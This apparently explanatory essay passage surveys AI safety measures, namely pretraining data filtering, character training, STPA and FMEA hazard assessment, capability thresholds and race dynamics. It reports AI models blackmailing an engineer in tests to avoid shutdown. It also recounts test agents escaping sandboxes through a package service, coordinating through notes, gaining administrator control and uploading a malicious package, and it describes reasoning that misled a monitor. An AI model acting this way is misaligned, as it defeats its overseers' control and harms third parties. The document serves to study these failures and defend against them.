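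The model could still reverse the harmless sentences. When the researchers started its answer for it, it gave the dangerous information 30.6% of the time, rising to 43.2% after harmless retraining. Rewriting did worse, with rates of 43% and 62%. Deleting every mention of a harmful effect almost eliminated the problem, but cut accuracy on safe questions from about 73% to 54%. Reflections kept accuracy at 75%, and attacks succeeded 7.6% and 2.2% of the time.

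This toy world is simpler than real virology, and reversing "B causes heart failure" is much easier than reconstructing a laboratory method from a textbook. But leading models also reason far better than a model with 135 million weights, so a filter that works well on a weak model could leave enough information for a strong one to infer what was removed.

### What tools and trusted users can put back

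A model can also use information that was missing from its training data if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models each question with the abstract of a paper containing the answer. The filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking, which had failed quickly under retraining, made models much worse at using the supplied text, so it complements filtering. No defence they tested withstood retraining and supplied text together.

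A model may give only limited help to someone who can already find the right paper. But a novice may not understand the paper, and a capable model could explain it and turn it into a plan. Developers of agents with web access therefore need other safeguards as well as filtering.

Supplying text could also make up for some of what vaccine researchers lose through filtering. A company that hosts its model could connect it to a database of the missing papers for verified laboratories only. Some loss would probably remain, because a model that looks up papers on request is unlikely to match one trained on them.

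*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Anthropic, 2026) studies another approach, which confines dual-use knowledge to certain modules inside a model that the developer can switch on or off. One pretraining run could then produce both a model with virology knowledge for trusted laboratories and one without it for the public. This would remove much of the extra cost of training two versions, but a developer publishing the weights would have to leave the virology module out for everyone.

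Developers of specialised biology models already accept some loss of capability by filtering training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the genetic model Evo 2 was trained without data on viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, animals and plants. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Both models learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary text, so results from chatbots may not apply to them.

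### What leading developers do

Several leading developers said in 2025 that they filtered harmful text from pretraining, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how well it worked. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, is unusually detailed. The company filtered out sexual content and sensitive personal data, but put off filters for specific harms until future models.

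Beam's safeguards against weapons and hacking requests therefore come mainly from post-training. In Reflection AI's own conversational test, Beam refuses or redirects about 89% of harmful requests and complies with about 82% of harmless ones. The company judged that releasing it added no material risk beyond that of comparable open models. That may be right, but if every developer uses the same comparison, none has much reason to be the first to filter its pretraining data.

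Anthropic has published more about shaping a model's character than about removing knowledge. In 2025, its researchers found that Claude Opus 4 and models from other companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace much of this behavior to pretraining. They think that when Claude faced a situation its safety training hadn't covered, it fell back on what it had read about AI, including a lot of science fiction. In one test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

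Their remedy resembles pretraining but comes just after it. Before teaching the model to chat, they trained it on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and on stories about AIs acting well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller model, the advantage lasted through later reinforcement learning.

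Explaining the reasons also helped in post-training. Training a model on thousands of examples of simply not misbehaving in similar tests reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude gave people thoughtful advice on their own ethical dilemmas, cut it to about 1%. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader check of behaviour than one trained on cases resembling the test.

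Two related studies suggest that such documents affect what a model learns later. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that adding text about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion weights cut misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

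Anthropic has used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Opus 4.5, so the methods are compatible with building a leading product. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence of how the methods work as models grow, and they don't consider them a complete solution. Their work also covers only what Claude does on its own initiative, not misuse by other people.

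### An experiment at frontier scale

Most of these experiments used models with between 1 and 7 billion weights, while leading open models have hundreds of billions. Rathi and Radford's results suggest that filtering becomes more effective as models get larger, but larger models may also be better at deducing what the filter removed. Only an experiment on large models can show which effect is stronger.

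A developer could pretrain four versions of the same model: one on ordinary text, one with dangerous knowledge removed token by token, one with harmful text rewritten and refusals added, and one with both changes. All four would then get the same post-training. Four full-sized runs would be extremely expensive, so the developer could train all four versions at several smaller sizes, repeat some runs to measure chance variation, and train only the ordinary version and the most promising alternative at full size. If the results at smaller sizes correctly predicted the full-sized result, later developers could rely on cheaper tests.

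Outside experts would receive the weights and try to restore the dangerous ability with budgets of, say, $1,000, $100,000 and $10 million. They should be allowed to combine search tools with retraining, because that combination defeated every defence O'Brien's team tried. The testers could have novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks that need the same skills as dangerous ones, instead of relying on multiple-choice questions. The main result would be the cost of the cheapest successful attack.

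As with any guardrail, the result matters only if people can't get the same help from a freely available model. If they can't, a $5 million cost would exclude nearly everyone except governments and very wealthy groups.

The developer would also need to measure what legitimate users lose. Vaccine researchers, doctors and biology students could do their normal work with each version without knowing which one they had, and the developer could check whether access to a private database makes up for any loss. The developer should also test each version before and after retraining on harmless data, since Maini's models looked equally safe until they were retrained on mathematics.

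The developer should probably send the detailed findings to bodies such as AISI and CAISI instead of publishing them in full, because a list of the texts that best restored the dangerous ability would help an attacker. It could still publish the cost of each successful attack, the size of the models and the losses to legitimate users.

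## How hazard assessment fits into development

Filters, refusals and classifiers deal with dangers that somebody has already thought of. Developers use hazard assessment to look for the others. For example, a developer can filter virology out of a model's training data, teach the model to refuse harmful requests and add good classifiers, and still have an accident because hundreds of test machines share one password. Engineers in older industries start hazard assessment before they have anything to test, and AI developers could do the same if enough of their hazards are visible that early.

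### What a comprehensive assessment contains

A comprehensive assessment has eight parts. Here they are for an office assistant that reads incoming email and can pay invoices, with invented numbers:

| Part | What the analyst has to settle | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System boundary | What the assessment includes | The model, the mailbox, the payment system, the staff and anyone who can write to them |
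| Losses | Outcomes that nobody involved will accept | Money goes to a thief |
| Hazards | States that could lead to a loss | The assistant can pay on a stranger's instructions |
| Causes | How the system gets into that state | The model confuses text in an email with orders from its user |
| Likelihood and severity | How often, and how bad | 20 fraudulent emails a year; the assistant obeys one in ten and pays £5,000 |
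| Preventive measures | What would stop it | An employee approves every payment to a new account |
| Remaining risk | What still gets through | The employee approves one false invoice in 20 out of habit |
| Decision | What the result can change | Above £2,000 a year of remaining risk, the assistant loses the power to pay |

If n is the number of fraudulent emails a year, p the chance that the assistant obeys one, e the share of false payments that the employee stops, and L the loss from each payment, the remaining risk is

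n × p × (1 − e) × L.

With these numbers, the approval step cuts the expected loss from £10,000 a year to £500, so the assistant can still make payments. Nobody can fill in such a formula for an epidemic, so safety engineers use rough bands such as "remote" and "catastrophic". Using these bands at least requires them to state which dangers they rank above others.

The system boundary is especially hard to define for general-purpose models. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf addressed this by borrowing a concept from self-driving cars, the "operational design domain". This is a statement of the conditions a system is meant to work in, such as motorways in dry weather. Without one, nobody can say whether a model is safe, because the same model may be harmless in a bank's chat window and dangerous as an agent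 with full access to a hospital's network. A developer that can't list every use can still assess the main ones separately, and assess again when the model is put to any other use.

The decision is easy to leave out, because a long document looks thorough without one. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge and serious safety problems that persisted while formal procedures were followed. An analyst can guard against this by writing down beforehand which findings would lead to which changes.

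### Failure mode analysis and STPA

Engineers have two main ways of looking for causes. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts. The analyst lists every component and every way it can fail, then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, S, for how often it occurs, O, and for how hard it is to detect, D. Multiplying the scores gives a priority:

S × O × D.

Suppose a team multiplies scores for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. A crash of the server that runs a classifier scores 8 × 3 × 2 = 48, and a slow decline in the classifier's accuracy scores 6 × 4 × 8 = 192. The team should look at the decline first, mainly because it is much harder to notice. The product is only a rough guide, since a failure with a severity of 8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as one with a severity of 4.

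FMEA works well for things that break. But Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* that most accidents in complex systems that depend on software come from unsafe interactions between components that each work as designed. NASA's Mars lander was lost that way. A classifier that blocks a security team's request, as its developer trained it to, hasn't failed in the usual engineering sense, so an analyst who lists failures may never record the problem.

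Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Nancy Leveson's method, starts from the losses instead. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

1. List the losses and the hazards that could lead to them. Turning each hazard round gives a constraint, such as "the assistant must not pay on a stranger's instructions".
2. Draw the control structure: who or what gives orders, what each order acts on, and what information comes back.
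3. Take each order, or "control action", and ask how it could lead to a hazard if it is missing, if somebody gives it when they shouldn't, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out what could make each of those happen.

A controller can be a program, a person or a team, so the diagram should include the classifier, the engineer on call and the manager who approves a release. In the third stage, the analyst deliberately ignores whether a safeguard already exists. Otherwise, the analyst may be tempted to skip a danger because another department is supposed to have dealt with it.

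Mylius's best practical evidence is a pilot study at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months applied STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects whose earlier discovery, according to Google, "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a good result for so little work. But the incidents had already happened, and it is easier to see that a defect matters after learning what it led to.

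The method is tedious, since a system with 30 control actions gives the analyst 120 questions to answer before any work on causes. Researchers increasingly use language models to draft the answers. Tetteh and colleagues built a tool that creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, action and type of error, so that none is skipped. It produced between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system. They warn that unsupervised models cite safety standards that don't exist and write constraints too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". Someone who knows the system still has to decide which unsafe actions deserve attention.

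### Four ways a block can cause a loss

For a hosted model with a cybersecurity classifier, for example, the boundary includes the developer, the model, the classifier, the users, and the computer systems that those users might attack or defend. The two losses to prevent are an attacker damaging somebody's systems with the model's help and a defender suffering damage that the model could have helped to prevent. The control action is "block this request".

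| The block is | What happens | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | A jailbreak disguises a request for an exploit, or the classifier crashes and the software lets everything through | The owner of the attacked system |
| Wrongly given | A team under attack submits the intruder's commands for analysis and gets a refusal | The team's company and its customers |
| Late | The classifier flags the conversation after an agent has already written the exploit and run it | The owner of the attacked system |
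| Kept up too long | One flagged message locks a defender's account for the rest of the day | The defender's company and its customers |

A block can also end too soon, for example if it covers a single message and the attacker gets the answer by rephrasing.

In a result from June, Anthropic's guardrail on Fable 5 flagged nearly every attempt to build an exploit, but only after 27 turns on average. An analyst using STPA would ask whether that was too late and what the model had produced before the flag, because an attacker who has most of an exploit may be able to finish it elsewhere.

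The two rows about defenders follow from the definition of a hazard. A security team that can't get its logs analysed is in a state that is harmless on a quiet day but leads to a loss when an intruder is still inside the network. Hugging Face's responders were in that state in July, though probably too late to affect the attack itself. The programmer Simon Willison called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting people's ability to secure software. If the developer's list of losses includes harm to defenders as well as help to attackers, wrongful blocks need an owner, an estimate and a preventive measure, like any other hazard. Otherwise, they will end up with the customer service department.

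The estimate needn't be precise to be useful. Suppose the developer blocks 200,000 security requests a month, one in 1,000 of them comes from a team in the middle of an incident, and one in 20 of those teams has no other capable model ready. That leaves ten teams a month without a model's help during an incident. The developer could check the figure by reading a sample of blocked requests and asking the users what happened next.

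Legitimate requests get blocked for several reasons, and each suggests a different remedy. The classifier has no information about who is asking, and verification takes days, so a team under attack needs a faster way to get access. Blocked users may have nobody to appeal to. And if the engineers who maintain the classifier hear only about the attacks it missed, and never about the legitimate requests it blocked, they will keep making it stricter.

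A good constraint might be that a verified response team can get a wrongful block lifted within 15 minutes, at any hour. The developer can test this with a drill. The constraint also creates a new control action, lifting a block, which has four possible errors of its own. For example, an attacker might impersonate a response team, or a temporary exemption might stay in force for a year. With STPA, the same people examine both dangers, but the method doesn't determine how much of one to accept in order to reduce the other.

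### From concept to operation

The questions change as development goes on, along with the evidence and the options:

| Stage | Main question | Evidence | What the developer can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Which users, uses and powers does the product need? | Earlier models and past accidents | Nearly everything, including whether to build it |
| Data and pretraining | What should the model never learn? | Tests of the filter, results from small models | The data, until the run starts |
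| Post-training | What should it refuse, and has the latest round of training undone anything? | Safety and ability scores after each round | Refusals and habits |
| Testing | What can it do with its guardrails off, and what could it reach meanwhile? | Uplift studies, red teams, checks on the test machines | The test set-up, the guardrails, the release date |
| Release | Who gets which abilities, and what happens when a guardrail is wrong? | Both error rates, for each group of users | Access, permissions, fallbacks |
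| Operation | What did we miss? | Incidents, complaints, misuse reports | Classifiers, accounts and permissions, if the developer hosts the model |

Further down the table, the evidence improves but the developer has fewer options, as Collingridge predicted, so no single stage is right for a one-time assessment. At the concept stage, the assessment should concentrate on powers and boundaries, which the developer chooses, and leave exact abilities for later. The developer should then reopen it whenever the model gets a new tool, more training or a new group of users, and after any incident. Research by Rismani and colleagues, as summarised by Kierans and colleagues, supports this. It found that STPA and FMEA identified hazards in machine-learning systems but needed continuous monitoring after deployment to remain workable.

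In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022), Khlaaf and colleagues described an early OpenAI effort to identify the hazards of Codex, a model that turned plain-English descriptions into computer code. They considered technical, social, political and economic harms. They tied the analysis to the model's capabilities by evaluating how well Codex handled increasingly complex and abstract instructions, compared with a person.

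Codex also shows how quickly such an assessment goes out of date. It mostly offered suggestions to a programmer, who read the code and decided whether to run it. A coding agent in 2026 writes the code, runs it and acts on the result, sometimes working for hours. A control structure drawn in 2022 would be wrong for this agent, even if its code were no worse than Codex's, because a programmer no longer checks the code before it runs.

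### Capability thresholds

Leading AI companies mostly organise their safety work around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models and reviews companies' claims about risk, compared the published policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found thresholds in nine of the policies, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight.

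OpenAI's policy has two capability levels. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats, and OpenAI then needs adequate safeguards before release. A model reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

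Thresholds are valuable because a company states in advance what it will do about a result, whereas many assessments aren't tied to a decision. They also focus attention on the few dangers that could kill very many people. But Mylius found no systematic method for choosing those dangers in the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, only workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts.

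According to the wording that METR quotes, OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices against a baseline of the tools available in 2021. Fixing the baseline keeps the threshold from moving each time somebody publishes a better open-weight model, but it also lets a model cross the threshold by giving help that any misuser can already get from a downloadable model.

The largest gap in capability thresholds is that they cover only the model, while many hazards come from the system around it. A company could follow its policy fully and still have test machines that share a password, and no contact for security defenders when safeguards block their work. Testing the model's biology or hacking skills would not detect either problem.

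A threshold also no longer determines what a company will do if the company can change the consequence of crossing it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that the third version of Anthropic's policy abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary flexibility. Flexibility is reasonable when the science is changing, but it gives outsiders less reason to rely on the threshold.

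The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with EU law, is closer to a full hazard assessment. Signatories identify risks, describe scenarios, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They also define risk tiers. The Code, as quoted by METR, requires the tiers to be measurable and to include at least one that the model hasn't reached. Signatories may base the tiers on a model's tendencies or on estimates of risk as well as on its abilities.

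But the Code deals with very large-scale harm and names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories have to look for other risks too, yet a developer could follow the Code carefully and still treat a blocked security team as a commercial matter. Thresholds and tiers are best used as one part of an assessment, to decide which safeguards each level of capability requires.

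### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an example of a leading company's assessment. Its section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its makers didn't intend, makes a safety case from eight claims. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that "threat modeling is sufficient". The claim about threat modelling matters a lot because if Anthropic has overlooked an important danger, good evidence about the others won't help. The company also lists limitations, including that abilities might change suddenly as models grow and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

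In October, three METR researchers assessed this section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in July was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, rather than because the safeguards or the alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

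The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto or redact what they wrote, though it redacted nothing. Even so, their reasoning should worry anyone who relies on the conclusion. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't very capable, that argument gets weaker with each release, and safeguards must be able to keep models safe before it fails.

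In November, METR reviewed a different part of the same report, with much more access to private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI speeds up AI research itself. METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR had found that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. A threshold is of little use as an early warning if the company and a well-informed reviewer can't agree, months later, whether its models have crossed it.

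Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. For hazards like this, the likelihood row of an assessment may remain close to a guess for some time, even with better documents. The developer can still fill in the row on preventive measures and give more weight to those that would work even if the guess were wrong.

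### Unforeseen abilities and foreseeable accidents

The first argument against relying on foresight is that developers can't foresee all of a model's abilities. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 could predict properties of viral shells, the protein coats that enclose a virus's genes, although it hadn't trained the model to do so. Planners could not have confidently listed this ability in advance. They could have expected some surprise in biology and arranged broad tests and a limited first release, but those are ways to cope with not knowing which abilities will appear. A developer that wanted to filter out only the data behind this ability would not have known what to remove.

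The accidents of 2026 point the other way. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July escaped through a gap in their isolation. The test machines needed software packages, and they got them through an internal service that could fetch material from outside. Many of the machines used the same credentials for it. Some of the tasks were also impossible, by mistake, and the agents kept looking for other ways to succeed. OpenAI describes two months of warnings in its technical report:

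- On 8 May, an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed.
- By 13 May, agents were using the service to leave notes for one another.
- By 26 May, agents had got onto the internet through it. An internal team noticed some of this at around that time.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test run that was using the service as a message board and a way around the network. The staff on call advised that they needn't stop the run.
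- On 5 July, after the service had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it.
- On 7 July, after repairs, hacking tests resumed. Agents were back on the internet a day later.

In STPA's terms, the control action was "stop the tests". OpenAI didn't take it on 27 June and ended it too soon on 7 July. Feedback was also poor, because the leaders responsible for incidents hadn't understood what the message board meant. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

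All this looks simpler in hindsight than it was. OpenAI had considered unauthorised connections and put controls in place, but the agents got past them by exploiting unknown flaws in the package service. No assessor would have predicted those particular flaws, but it was reasonable to ask what would happen if the agents found a flaw in that service. OpenAI was testing whether its agents could find unknown flaws in software, and only a piece of software separated them from the internet.

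Anthropic's four incidents had a simpler cause. Claude's instructions for tests built by an outside partner said that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic reported in July that neither company had known. The instructions also didn't limit which systems Claude could attack. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password from one of them to get into a security company's database.

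Before each test, a machine that is supposed to be offline can try to contact an outside address and cancel the test if it connects. This check takes a few lines of code. Without one, the fourth incident, from January, went undiscovered until August. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the machines had been isolated as intended.

Anthropic's explanation of the models' behaviour changed over the summer, which strengthens the case for foresight. In July, it said the incidents were closer to operational failures and that Claude seemed to have believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, attributed the incidents to operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September, after closer study,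 the company concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards seeing a simulation despite considerable evidence against it. Under any of these explanations, a working barrier would have prevented the harm. To see that a barrier was needed, the test's designers only had to recognise that an agent with no guardrails and an open connection was a hazard.

The behaviour itself was much harder to foresee. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and the company had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and couldn't be solved within its limits. When Anthropic recreated the situation afterwards, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. One kind of monitor that Anthropic ran on the old records missed the Mythos 5 incident because the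 model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. Developers can't isolate an agent that has to work on a customer's live systems, so safety in ordinary use depends much more on the agent's behaviour, which developers are bad at predicting.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a fifth incident, which involved no hidden fault. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for the tests, as was then its standard practice. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard in its hacking tests. An earlier assessment could have led to the same decision, since AISI already knew about the connection.

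All these tests ran without the safeguards that protect ordinary users. Anthropic found that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce its models' tendency to attack the infrastructure around them by a factor of more than 100. Before anyone switches off a guardrail for a test, somebody should have to write down what will replace it during the test.

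Developers can foresee a good deal about the systems they design themselves, such as connections, passwords, permissions and who can stop a run. They are much worse at predicting what a new model will be able to do or how it will behave in an unfamiliar situation. A hazard assessment at the start is worth doing just for what developers can foresee, but it should assume that the model will also surprise them.

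### A fair test of foresight

Anyone who analyses the July break-in now knows how it ended, so a convincing test has to use incidents that haven't happened yet. Before a new model enters testing, three teams could get the same design documents and the same number of working hours. One would use STPA, one FMEA, and one the kind of expert workshop companies hold now. Each would give its list of hazards to an outside body, which would keep the lists sealed for a year and then compare them with the developer's full record of incidents and near misses.

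The main result would be the share of incidents whose cause was on each list. An entry should score only if it was specific enough for the developer to know what to change. Otherwise, a team could win by writing "the model does something harmful". The judges should also count the entries that matched no incident, because a list of 2,000 hazards would cover most incidents but be too long to help an engineer. They should treat wrongful blocks that harmed defenders as incidents too.

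One developer probably wouldn't have enough incidents for the test. If a team foresaw 15 out of 20, its true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%, too wide a range to tell a good method from a mediocre one. Several companies would have to take part and share their near misses, or the test would have to run for several years. Judging by Google's pilot, the analysis would cost little compared with training a leading model.

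If the lists included most incidents that came from test set-ups and permissions but few that came from new abilities, developers should put their early effort into the design of the system and rely on staged release for the rest. If STPA did no better than a workshop, developers could use the workshop, which is less tedious. If all three teams missed most of the incidents, there would be much less reason to trust any safety plan that a developer makes before it has a model to test.

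## Can a developer afford restraint when rivals show none?

A hazard assessment can produce an expensive answer, such as holding a model back for two months. Whether a developer can act on it depends partly on what its rivals do in those two months. Suppose developers A and B are about to release similar models, and each can either finish its safety work or skip some of it. These payoffs are invented. They combine profit with the developer's own share of any harm, and A's comes first:

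| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A cuts safety | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both developers would rather both be careful than both cut safety. But if B is careful, A gets 4 by cutting safety instead of 3, and if B cuts safety, A gets 2 by cutting it too instead of 1. B faces the same choice, so both cut safety and each gets 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

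The game changes if the payoff for cutting safety alone falls to only 2.5, perhaps because customers leave after an accident. A developer would then do best to copy its rival, staying careful if the rival did. Each would need good evidence of what the other was doing more than it would need a threat of punishment.

Developers also face the same choice again with every new model. Suppose each stays careful until the other cuts safety, then cuts it permanently, and let w be the chance of another round. Staying careful is worth 3 / (1 − w) in total, and cutting now is worth 4 + 2w / (1 − w), so staying careful is the better choice when w is above one half. Leading developers release models every few months, so they easily meet this condition. But a developer can only respond to a shortcut it notices, and rivals can't see most of each other's safety work.

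*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players responded to their opponent's last move, and that those who were behind chose the unsafe option more readily. The researchers conclude that competition can make a risk worth taking even for someone who judges the risk correctly.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety the competing teams would give up in a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

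Take the case where nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases the disaster is now more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ / (e × n),

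or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. With μ = 1, the formulas for this and two other cases give:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More rivals and more hostility make disaster more likely here. More surprisingly, information about the teams' capabilities can also raise the risk. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows the runner-up is close has to give up safety to stay in front. AI companies publish benchmark scores with every release, so the last column probably best matches their situation.

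When μ, the other important number, is large, skill decides the race and a team gains very little by skimping on safety. Two teams with an enmity of 1 that know nothing about their capabilities choose full safety once μ reaches 2. The experiments on the safety tax are relevant here because a developer that can teach refusals with almost no loss of ability has little to gain by leaving them out, although the delay from months of testing is harder to reduce.

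Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race with one prize. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. A developer can be far more cautious if coming second by two months means losing only some sales than if it means losing everything. People who expect AI to start improving itself very quickly tend to think that losing everything is closer to the truth.

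### When safer technology doesn't lower the risk

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) concerns two states competing for a military advantage. Each can use the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn more, and a disaster would hurt both.

In one of their numerical examples, enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead. If each use of the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, both states can hold back, and they use the safer version only if the laggard catches up. Between about 17% and 20%, the leader no longer waits for the laggard to catch up. Below about 17%, both use the most powerful version they have at every opportunity. So researchers who cut the risk per use from 21% to 16% could make a disaster more likely overall, because states that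 would have held back would now use the most powerful version whenever they could.

Drivers do something similar if they go faster because their brakes are better. But once the states already use the most powerful version, further safety improvements reduce the total risk. A given improvement is also more likely to help when rivals are hostile, because they were more likely to take the risk anyway.

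Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces a related model for companies, in which a safety breakthrough can leave the systems they release as risky as before. For example, a company might use a better classifier as a reason to release a more dangerous model sooner. Checking whether this happens would require measuring the harm from released models as well as the quality of their guardrails.

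The two models differ on close races. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a fully informed leader is forced to take risks when the runner-up is close. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the most dangerous competitor can be a hostile laggard with enough ability to win by gambling, and the risk falls if it catches up. A laggard doesn't gamble if it has no realistic chance of winning or could live with losing. Holding a rival back could therefore make it more reckless, unless it is so far behind that gambling is hopeless.

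### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI wrote its rivals' behaviour into its safety policy in April 2025. If another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, it announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI set itself four conditions:

- confirm rigorously that the risks have really changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
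- judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The clause drew criticism at the time (Fortune, 2025). It turns the substitution argument into a policy, and the third condition is the right one for that argument, although OpenAI itself decides whether that condition is met. The fourth is weaker than it sounds, because if every developer had the same clause, the least careful one would set the level and the others could settle just above it. OpenAI still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation in a separate, later document on how it meets Californian and European rules.

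Anthropic's earlier promise to slow down or stop, which it dropped in February 2026, went further. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause if adequate protections weren't ready before its models reached the next level of danger. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive explained the change by saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

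Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, gives the longer argument. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen". That version was still current on 2 December, and it makes three commitments about competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

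| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their protections, and to delay until it does |
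| A competitor has a clearly better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic's commitments don't cover the hard case, in which a close competitor is careless or nobody can tell how careful it is. In that case, Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" but doesn't promise to. In terms of the two-developer game, it has committed to being careful when the other developer is careful and kept its options open otherwise. This strategy is sensible if both developers can see each other's safety work, but if they can't, a single secretive rival is enough to release Anthropic from the second commitment.

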